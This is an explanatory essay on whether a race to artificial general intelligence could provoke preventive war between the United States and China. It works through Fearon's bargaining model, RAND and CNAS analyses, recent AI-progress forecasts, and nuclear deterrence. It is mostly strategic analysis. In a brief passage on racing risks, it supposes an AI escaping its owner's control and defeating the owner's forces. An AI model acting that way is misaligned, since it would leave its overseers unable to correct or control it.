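# Preventive War and the Risk of Conflict as AGI Approaches

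## Preventive war and the race to AGI: the basic ideas

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now. Historians and political scientists have long used the idea to explain great-power wars, and in the 2020s some of them began to apply it to artificial intelligence. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of important tasks. If the first state to build AGI would gain a large advantage over the others, a state that believed it was losing the race might attack the front-runner to stop it. Most of the writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China.

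Suppose an intelligence agency tells its government that a rival may be months from AGI. The government cannot be sure that the estimate is right, or that AGI would help the rival much. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation sorts predictions about what AGI could provide into four kinds: military and cyber power that no other state could resist, defences that would work even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. A leader who believes even one of these predictions, whether or not it is true, has a reason to act before the rival succeeds, because afterwards the rival would be harder to hurt and better able to hit back.

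Leaders who have a reason to attack may still decide not to. Mueller divides the path to an attack into two steps. First, the race must make leaders more interested in using force, through fear, overconfidence or confusion. Then deterrence must fail, meaning that the same leaders must decide that force is a good idea given what they might lose. He thinks discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the first step, but a frightened government may well stop at the second.

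### Preventive and preemptive attack

Preventive attack is easy to confuse with preemptive attack. A state preempts when it believes that an enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967, though historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. A state attacks preventively when it fears what an enemy will be able to do in months or years, even though no strike is imminent. Israel did this in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the reactor had started up.

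In the standard definition of preventive war, a state goes to war because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. Mueller deliberately uses a broader definition, which covers any armed or similar action to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations all count, and the target may be a data centre, a chip factory, a power line, the AI model itself or the people who build it. The broader definition suits the subject better because a government that wanted to slow a rival's AI programme would probably consider covert methods before missiles, and a definition limited to open war would exclude them.

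International law treats the two kinds of attack differently. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally and hold that a state must wait until the attack has begun. Others hold that an older customary right of self-defence survives alongside the Charter. They trace it to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate. On this view, a state may preempt an attack only if the attack is imminent.

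Hardly anyone thinks the UN Charter permits preventive war. In *A More Secure World* (2004), a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted the use of force against an imminent attack. They said that a state fearing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise force if it is persuaded. The main challenge to this view came from the United States, whose 2002 National Security Strategy proposed adapting the idea of an imminent threat to enemies with weapons of mass destruction. The strategy used the term preemption, but much of what it defended was prevention.

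A missile strike on a data centre where a company is training a large AI model would be unlawful on nearly any reading of international law, unless the Security Council approved it. Training a model is not an attack, and successful training does not by itself mean that the company's government is about to attack. The United States and China can each veto Security Council approval. The strike would also be an armed attack, which would give the victim a lawful claim to self-defence. The law on cyber sabotage is less clear. Many lawyers ask how closely its effects resemble those of a physical attack, and code that quietly spoiled a training run might break other rules without amounting to a "use of force".

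The line between the two kinds could blur in one case. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The strike would be preventive because no attack would be under way, but the government ordering it would almost certainly call it preemptive and might believe that it was.

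### AGI and the terms of the race

Writers define AGI differently. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the common definition, which is AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mueller also requires that the AI can improve itself and create new applications on its own. The difference matters here because a system that did office work as well as people do would make its owner richer over some years, giving rivals time to copy it, while one that improved itself might shift the balance of power before they could.

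Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measure the takeoff from the point when AI can do all of a company's coding. In *AI 2027*, a scenario their group, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025, superintelligence follows that point within the year.

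A state's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present ability. It can change quickly even if neither state slows down. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and doubles its pace while the follower's pace stays the same. After one year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen. Theft can shrink a lead even faster. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone with access can copy like any other file. A spy who stole them could erase most of a lead in a day, as long as the spy's government had the machines to run the model.

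Those machines, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI, are called compute. Compute is bulky, expensive and kept in fixed locations, so most discussion of air strikes focuses on it. But bombing it would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Power-transition theory

The belief that shifts in power cause war is far older than AI. Its best-known modern form is power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958 and later tested with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They describe world politics as a hierarchy in which one dominant state shapes the rules to suit itself and its friends. Below it are other great powers, some content with those rules and some not. States rise mainly through their own industrial growth, so alliances against them do little to stop them. The danger of war comes when a discontented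 challenger catches up with the dominant state or overtakes it, because only then does the challenger have a fair chance of winning. In the older balance-of-power view, by contrast, rough equality among the great powers keeps the peace. Organski and Kugler found that in great-power conflicts since 1860, the top contenders fought each other only when one was overtaking the other, and even then only about half the time.

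The main dispute is over who starts the war. Organski and Kugler say the challenger does. But a challenger that is growing faster than the leader improves its chance of winning by waiting, so it is hard to see why it would hurry. The declining state has more reason to. Jack Levy made this argument in a 1987 article on declining power and the preventive motive, and Dale Copeland built a theory on it in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), in which dominant states start major wars because they fear deep decline. Another objection to Organski and Kugler's theory is that the United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war. Defenders of the theory answer that the Americans were broadly content with the order Britain had made. That may well be right, but unless researchers measure contentment separately from whether war broke out, defenders can give the same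 answer for almost any peaceful case.

If China were about to overtake the United States through AI, Organski and Kugler would expect any attack to come from China, while Copeland would expect it to come from the United States. Copeland's account fits this case better, because an AGI race would make states fear what a rival will become. But both accounts rest on a small number of wars, and the shifts in power behind those wars mostly took decades. A shift that took months would lie well outside the record.

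### Three ways the race could lead to fighting

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. These motives are separate, and the states that have them can be in very different positions.

A state may attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI. The attacker is behind in the race, or thinks it soon will be, though it may be stronger in every other respect. It is under the most pressure to attack just before the rival succeeds. Stokes divides the competition into phases, and this case falls in the phase when a single state is about to reach AGI.

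A state that already has AGI may attack to keep its monopoly, because it fears losing its advantage when another state catches up. During the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it was in this position towards the Soviet Union. Such an attack would still be preventive, because the attacker expects its relative strength to fall. The attacker would also be at the height of its power, which might make its leaders more confident that they could get away with it.

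The two sides may also fight over something else, with AI raising the stakes. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan in which the United States or China attacks the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or to weaken its economy and armed forces. The targets might be the same data centres as in the other two cases, but the wish to stop AGI would not have caused the war. Estimates of how much danger AGI adds need to treat such a war separately, since much of its risk would exist without AI.

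Real governments could have several of these motives at once, and might not know which phase they were in. CNAS notes that the phases may not be distinct if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. A state might then attack to stop a rival from developing AGI when the rival already had it.

### The state of AI in late 2026

Much of this now seems less speculative and less distant than it did not long ago. Mueller wrote in September 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, but the evidence since then points to an earlier date.

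In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

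On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR access to its internal data for about eleven weeks and had let its staff give interviews. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. Its best guess was that AI was now speeding up the research itself, and it found no shortage of data or computing power holding the company back. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and the gain on messier work may be smaller. METR also judged that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important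 parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. This is a sensible commercial precaution, but it also matters for the question of war, because a foreign government learns that an American company has doubled its pace and cannot check how, or how far it will go.

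Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. AI that capable would more than satisfy most definitions of AGI. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the weights.

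METR's report was the largest single reason for the change in this forecast, so the forecast does not independently confirm METR's finding. The change was still large. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo had measured progress at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November the group put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up. These forecasters follow the field full time and publish their reasoning. An intelligence agency judging a foreign programme from outside could be surprised just as badly, and its government would have less time to decide what to do.

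The discussion in Washington already includes the use of force. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations of crises and disruption caused by advanced AI. Stokes's report recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. At an online event in early September, Stokes discussed options ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centres, and admitted that strikes could lead to all-out war. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, responded within days. He wrote that China should treat any such strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets in the United States, as the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 reported in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026).

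## Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

If the United States bombed Chinese data centres and China retaliated as Hu Xijin proposed, both countries would lose lives and wealth that a deal could have saved. Nearly every war involves such waste, and the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most accounts of war fail to explain it. Even if a government expects to gain from fighting, two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents them from reaching such an agreement.

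Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. A fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each at least $31. The set of deals that both prefer to fighting is the bargaining range. More generally, suppose a state would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it *a* and its opponent *b*, all measured as shares of what is in dispute. The state should accept any share above *p* − *a*, and the opponent should concede any share below *p* + *b*, so there is room for a deal as long as war costs something.

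Fearon assumes here that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the states can divide the prize. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the prize does not need to be divisible. The states could draw lots, with each side's odds the same as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. The difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the result.

A gain in power from AGI is therefore not enough by itself to make a state's rival attack. The stronger state can demand a better deal, but that only moves the bargaining range in its favour. The weaker state still does better to accept a deal within that range than to fight.

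### Private information and broken promises

Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If both people in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. States could try sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a war plan might spoil it. Fearon analyses a simple game in which one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and only the other knows its own costs of war. Letting the second state talk first does not change the risk of war, because it would say the same things whether its costs were high or low.

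Bargaining can also fail when both sides agree about the odds, because one of them cannot make a believable promise. Fearon compares this commitment problem to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. The problem also arises when the two sides are disputing a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because its leaders expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

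Preventive war is one of these cases. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might prevent an attack while it is still weak. But nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

### The condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value, such as territory or influence, in every period, taken here to be a year. The whole is worth 1 each year. Benefits a year away count δ times as much as benefits now, so with δ = 0.9, everything at stake from this year on is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. Each year the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ in the first year and with a higher probability, p₂, in any later year. War does one-time damage of c to the declining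 state.

If the declining state attacks in the first year, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will be stronger from the second year on and will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. The declining state will then be left with exactly what a war would give it at the new odds, (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. To make waiting more attractive, the rising state can offer concessions in the first year, but the most it can offer is everything, which is worth 1. So waiting is worth at most

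1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

The declining state attacks if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition for war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If δ = 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning will grow from 0.4 now to 0.44, the left side is 0.396 − 0.4, which is slightly below zero, so there is no war, whatever war would cost. The rising state still has to limit its demand to keep the peace. If war would cost the declining state 1, the rising state can demand only 0.14 of the total in the first year and 0.54 after that.

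If the rising state's chance of winning will instead grow to 0.8, the left side is 0.32. Since (1 − δ)² is only 0.01, the condition gives war unless c exceeds 32. That is more than three times the value of everything at stake, and no sensible government would fight at that cost. The formula fails here because it holds only while the rising state's later demand, p₂ + c(1 − δ), is no more than the whole. With p₂ at 0.8, the demand reaches the whole when c is 2. If war costs more than that, the rising state takes everything. Waiting is then worth 1 to the declining state, the benefit of the first year, while attacking is worth 6 − c. The true cutoff is therefore c = 5, half the value of everything at stake.

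| Rising state's later chance of winning | War costs 1 | War costs 4 | War costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | attack 5, wait 5.14: peace | attack 2, wait 2.44: peace | attack 0, wait 1: peace |
| 0.50 | attack 5, wait 4.6: war | attack 2, wait 1.9: war | attack 0, wait 1: peace |
| 0.80 | attack 5, wait 1.9: war | attack 2, wait 1: war | attack 0, wait 1: peace |

Below the cutoff, the cost of war, c, matters little. The declining state loses c even if it waits, because the rising state will later leave it with no more than it would get from a war, after subtracting c. Waiting only delays this loss by a year. With δ at 0.9, delaying a loss of 1 by a year saves 0.1. The state must weigh that small saving against the whole fall in its bargaining power.

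The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even though it does not expect the other side to attack it. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over the Americans. War can occur in this model without either state being malicious. Both states understand each other perfectly and want to avoid the costs of war, and the rising state would press its advantage simply because it could.

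Fearon does not claim that this mechanism often causes wars by itself. In July 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of Austria's way in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon thinks the fear of decline made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, but other causes, such as misjudging what Russia would do, may also have been needed to bring one about.

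### What the model leaves out

Every attack in Fearon's model is a full war that settles the dispute for good. A strike on a data centre or a sabotaged training run might settle nothing, because the attacker could miss or destroy buildings that the rival replaced within a year. The attacker would then face the same shift in power with an angrier opponent. A limited attack would also do the attacker less harm than a war would, at least if it stayed limited. The model cannot show how a government should weigh a limited attack that would probably fail against a full war that might succeed.

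Nuclear weapons are a larger omission. Fearon treats the cost of war as a fixed number, the same whether a state wins or loses. But a losing state with nuclear weapons could destroy the winner's cities, so the cost would depend on what the losing government chose to do. The cost of a nuclear exchange to either side would surely be more than half the value of what the United States and China have in dispute, and above that level the model predicts peace however large the shift in power.

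This is less reassuring if a government believes it could attack without starting a nuclear war, or if it expects something worse than losing every dispute. The cutoff of 5 assumes that the worst possible peace is worth zero. Leaders who thought a rival with AGI would destroy their state would value that peace far below zero and accept a more destructive war to avoid it. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, however, Fearon doubts that AGI will free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

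The model also treats each state as a single person who knows exactly when the shift will come. Real governments contain factions, which Powell shows can cause a war that the two states would avoid if each acted as one. A leader who is more likely to stay in office after a victory than after a compromise may prefer war, since the rival faction cannot promise to share power later. If the date of the shift is unclear, a cautious leader could have reason to wait for better evidence, while a nervous one could have reason to act before it is too late.

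### Sudden shifts and hidden ones

The costs of war have little effect in Fearon's version partly because the rising state makes all the demands, and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, and war destroys a fixed share of everything at stake. With the same numbers as before (a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and δ at 0.9), war breaks out only if it would destroy less than about 24 percent of the total. A real negotiation would probably fall somewhere between the two versions, so it is safer to trust the direction of Fearon's result than its size.

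The speed of the shift matters in both versions. Powell starts from what each state could secure by fighting. Because war is destructive, these two amounts add up to less than the total to be divided, and the difference is the surplus that peace creates. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus in a single period, because the rising state would then have to promise the declining state more than it will later be willing to hand over. He finds the same condition behind preemptive wars and some wars over strategic territory, where striking first or giving up a mountain pass also suddenly changes the odds.

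The earlier example shows that the speed of a shift can determine whether it leads to war. In Fearon's model, a jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in one year leads to war at any cost of fighting below 5. If the same rise comes in ten yearly steps of 0.04, no step is large enough to cause war, whatever the cost of fighting. The rising state can offset each small shift with a concession in the same year. A sudden jump would require more concessions than it can make before it becomes strong enough to stop making them.

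In these models, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy grows faster than another. But Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. They find that if its rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the government knows that building would bring an attack and so does not build. If the rival cannot see the investment, the government may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival can foresee this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it may attack a state that was building nothing. This happened in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

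A newer model, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, gives somewhat more reason for hope when states are unsure of each other's aims. In it, the declining state responds to a rising one with limited containment. The rising state then has less to gain by faking friendliness, so its cooperation is better evidence that it means well, and the declining state can hold off from war even when the coming shift is large. Preventive war remains rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own, and many officials in Washington and Beijing already think their countries' goals conflict.

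### Applying the theory to AGI

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two mechanisms, private information and the commitment problem, to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem is more dangerous. There is plenty of private information about AI. Satellites can find a data centre and help analysts estimate its capacity, but they cannot show which algorithms it runs, and a company may keep its best models secret. Still, a government with a few spies inside the leading project would have a fair idea of what its rival could do. Delaney thinks the commitment problem would be much harder to solve, though better lie detection might help, as might an AI that refused to help its own country dominate others.

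The argument depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. States that break treaties today lose some trade and allies, which gives them at least a weak reason to keep their word. No one could punish a state with a decisive advantage, so other states would have very little reason to trust any promise it made beforehand. Delaney estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a state would gain such an advantage if it alone built superintelligence. A rival might accept the technology, and even welcome a share of the wealth, if it could be sure that the owner would not use it for domination. Because it cannot be sure, it may have a self-interested reason to attack first. Delaney calls this a pre-emptive war, though by the usual definition it would be preventive.

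One reader who had studied the question replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, since even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces reliably. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product for some time, so that foreign governments would react to it as they did to computers rather than to the atomic bomb. The second objection weakens the argument more, because in Fearon's model a state need not fear total domination before it attacks. A rise in the rival's chances from 0.4 to a little over 0.5 is enough if the losses from war are less than half of what is at stake. But the declining state has to see the rise coming, and a government that mistook superintelligence for another office tool would not.

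China might be slow to see a coming shift in power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects China to follow American AI development closely and competently, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts would keep a Chinese government calm for a while. If the doubts then ended suddenly, the government would have little time left to bargain.

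Delaney thinks that more openness about AI capabilities would probably lower the risk of war, but admits that it could backfire. Debs and Monteiro's result supports this view if the leading state would rather slow down than be attacked. That condition may not hold, because American companies build AI mainly to make money, and their government would give up a great deal by stopping them. Openness might also make China more willing to fight, if it showed Beijing exactly how fast an American laboratory was moving. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, because it was then more confident about what he wanted.

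Burdette and Demelash put the pressures towards attack into a broader framework with four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes these variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430* from the version that RAND published. The expected shift and the cost correspond closely to terms in Fearon's condition. Including effectiveness partly makes up for his assumption that every attack is a decisive war.

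In Fearon's model, the stronger state always presses its advantage, so the belief that conflict is inevitable is not a separate factor. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands by a stronger rival as a form of conflict, so the declining state fears the same thing in both accounts. But they also allow that a government might expect a particular rival to behave decently, as Britain may have done when the United States overtook it. Leaders' beliefs about a rival's intentions could therefore matter as much as the balance of power.

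By these measures, preventive attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind will feel it has time to catch up. In both the first and revised versions of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, though they find an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one.

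Clark concludes from the framework that leaders who take AGI seriously are the most likely to attack over it, so people who explain the technology's power to governments may be raising the risk of war. Keeping governments ignorant would hardly be safer, since they would probably find out late and react in a hurry. But the risk is a reason not to exaggerate AGI's power to get a minister's attention.

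In Fearon's model, the two states bargain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also written for RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma that they play once. Both economies grow fastest if both states cooperate. But if China holds back, the United States gains by sabotaging it, and if China sabotages American projects, the United States does worse by holding back than by sabotaging China too. The same is true for China, so both choose sabotage, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

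Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because in many games players who expect to meet again can deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate next time. Fearon's gunslinger example suggests one way this can fail, since the threat is useless if the player who trusts the other may not survive to carry it out.

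In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual sabotage follows from the modeller's assumption that sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so it should not be treated as a prediction. That assumption may be false if sabotage seldom works or if the victim can trace it and retaliate hard. Root's last version changes the payoffs by adding dangers that build up for both countries during the race, such as misuse of AI, systems that do not do what their makers intend, and the spread of AI to other actors. If these dangers grow large enough, the two governments could come to prefer cooperating to limit the spread of AGI.

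## How much power AGI might give the first state to build it

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a state's motive to attack depends on how much it expects its chances in a war to worsen. A government has no reason to bomb a rival's data centre if it expects the rival's AGI to bring only better office software, but it may think it has little to lose by attacking if it expects the rival to become unbeatable. Because AGI does not yet exist, governments can only forecast how much a rival's AGI would worsen their chances.

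Leaders will act on whichever forecast they believe. Mueller argues, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that their beliefs about AGI matter more for the risk of war than how fast it is actually coming or what it will do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the race to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

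Similar fears exist in China. The *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). These researchers do not decide policy, but Chinese leaders assessing the danger of American AI would probably hear from people who had read their work.

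It is much less clear whether such fears are justified. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reviews about 300 sources and concludes that AGI could fundamentally alter the distribution of economic and military power, but notes that experts disagree about how much.

### The case for a decisive advantage

The boldest claim is that AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage" over all other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), and some people in the AI industry expect something close to such an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the military advantage would be "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,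 who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

People who expect such an advantage usually mean one or more of the four capabilities on Mueller's list. The first is military and cyber power that no other state could resist. An AI that found flaws in an enemy's networks faster than the enemy could repair them might shut down the enemy's radar and communications at the start of a war. It might also combine satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals to locate missile launchers and submarines that human analysts would miss.

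A defence against a large nuclear attack could matter even more, because a state that had one could make nuclear threats without fearing retaliation. The defence would not have to be perfect if the state could also destroy most of the enemy's weapons before they were launched.

Explosive economic growth would take longer to change the balance of power. If AI could do research and run factories, a country could invest its output in more chips and machines, which would raise output again, until it could outbuild every other country. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself and becomes lasting dominance.

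A state might also use AI to control what people in a rival country believe. This could mean only better propaganda, but in the extreme case an AI could turn a population against its government or persuade the country's leaders to give in without a fight.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it brought a very sudden leap in capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or could see what was coming and interfere. If nuclear deterrence survived, a state that could still destroy the leading state's cities would not have to submit. They see a weaker case that AGI short of superintelligence would be decisive, since a state might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from building it first.

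### Why the case for racing is also a reason for war

Americans who favour a race argue that if superintelligence would be decisive, the United States cannot let China build it first. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise for the sake of argument, but argue that if Chinese leaders understand the stakes as well as the Americans do, they will see an American project as a threat to their state's survival and may risk war to stop it. They could reason that a limited attack, with cyber tools or conventional missiles, might remove the American lead without provoking a nuclear response, while doing nothing would leave China permanently insecure.

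A state could escape this danger only if its rivals did not realise how important the technology was, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race. Katzke and Futerman think a project large enough to build AGI would probably be impossible to hide. And if China had a good chance of winning, the United States could not count on the victory meant to justify the race.

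Racing would be dangerous even if nobody attacked. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if the owner lost control of it, and Katzke and Futerman think losing control is most likely if the AI's capability leaps very suddenly. If the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have so much power at home that democratic checks on them would probably fail.

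Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and each races only because it fears the other will. Reliable inspections could then be enough to stop the race. Root begins instead with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does.

That conclusion depends on their assumption that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate others, or thought it could easily control a superintelligence, might still prefer to win the race. Their argument about war requires only that the rival share the racers' belief that AGI would give a decisive advantage. For example, an American official who promises Congress dominance through AGI also gives China a reason to attack.

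### Nuclear deterrence after AGI

Fearon rejects the premise, arguing in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence would probably leave nuclear states able to destroy one another's cities. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he holds that nuclear weapons transformed war because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has had no noticeable success in coercing it to stop developing them. If Fearon is right, the United States could grow many times richer through AGI and still face the same difficulty in invading or coercing a nuclear state.

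To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. A superintelligence might produce better simulations, but the government using it would have little basis for deciding how far to trust them.

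Destroying an enemy's entire nuclear arsenal is demanding, even for an attacker that rarely misses. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, and these chances were independent, it would destroy all 200 only about 13 percent of the time. If it also had a missile shield with a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving weapon, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that at least one got through. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a single mistake about where submarines patrol could leave many weapons untouched.

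The threatened state could also make the attacker's task harder, even without AGI of its own:

- **Hiding.** It could move missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, or place weapons on the seabed, in orbit or inside the enemy's own country.
- **Randomising.** A general who chose between plans by tossing a coin in private would give an AI nothing to predict, at least until the order went out.
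- **Air-gapping.** It could cut its nuclear control systems off from outside networks more thoroughly. A cyberattack that still got through would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.
- **Avoiding missiles.** A missile shield cannot stop a bomb that arrives by ship or in a smuggler's cargo. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields, and Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

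Fearon draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). A disarming strike requires sensor fusion, which means merging data from many sensors into one picture of where the enemy's weapons are. Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that no computer could do this well enough for such a strike, and that the defender can make it harder with decoys. Such results often concern guaranteed solutions to the hardest cases, and many military tasks need only a good guess. A disarming strike needs more than that, because the weapons missed through a few wrong guesses could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

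Some writers think arguments of this kind underestimate how strange AGI would be. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects it to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally, so that conventional military frameworks could not contain it. Fearon answers that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what AGI could not do. He admits that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat his argument, but considers that fanciful.

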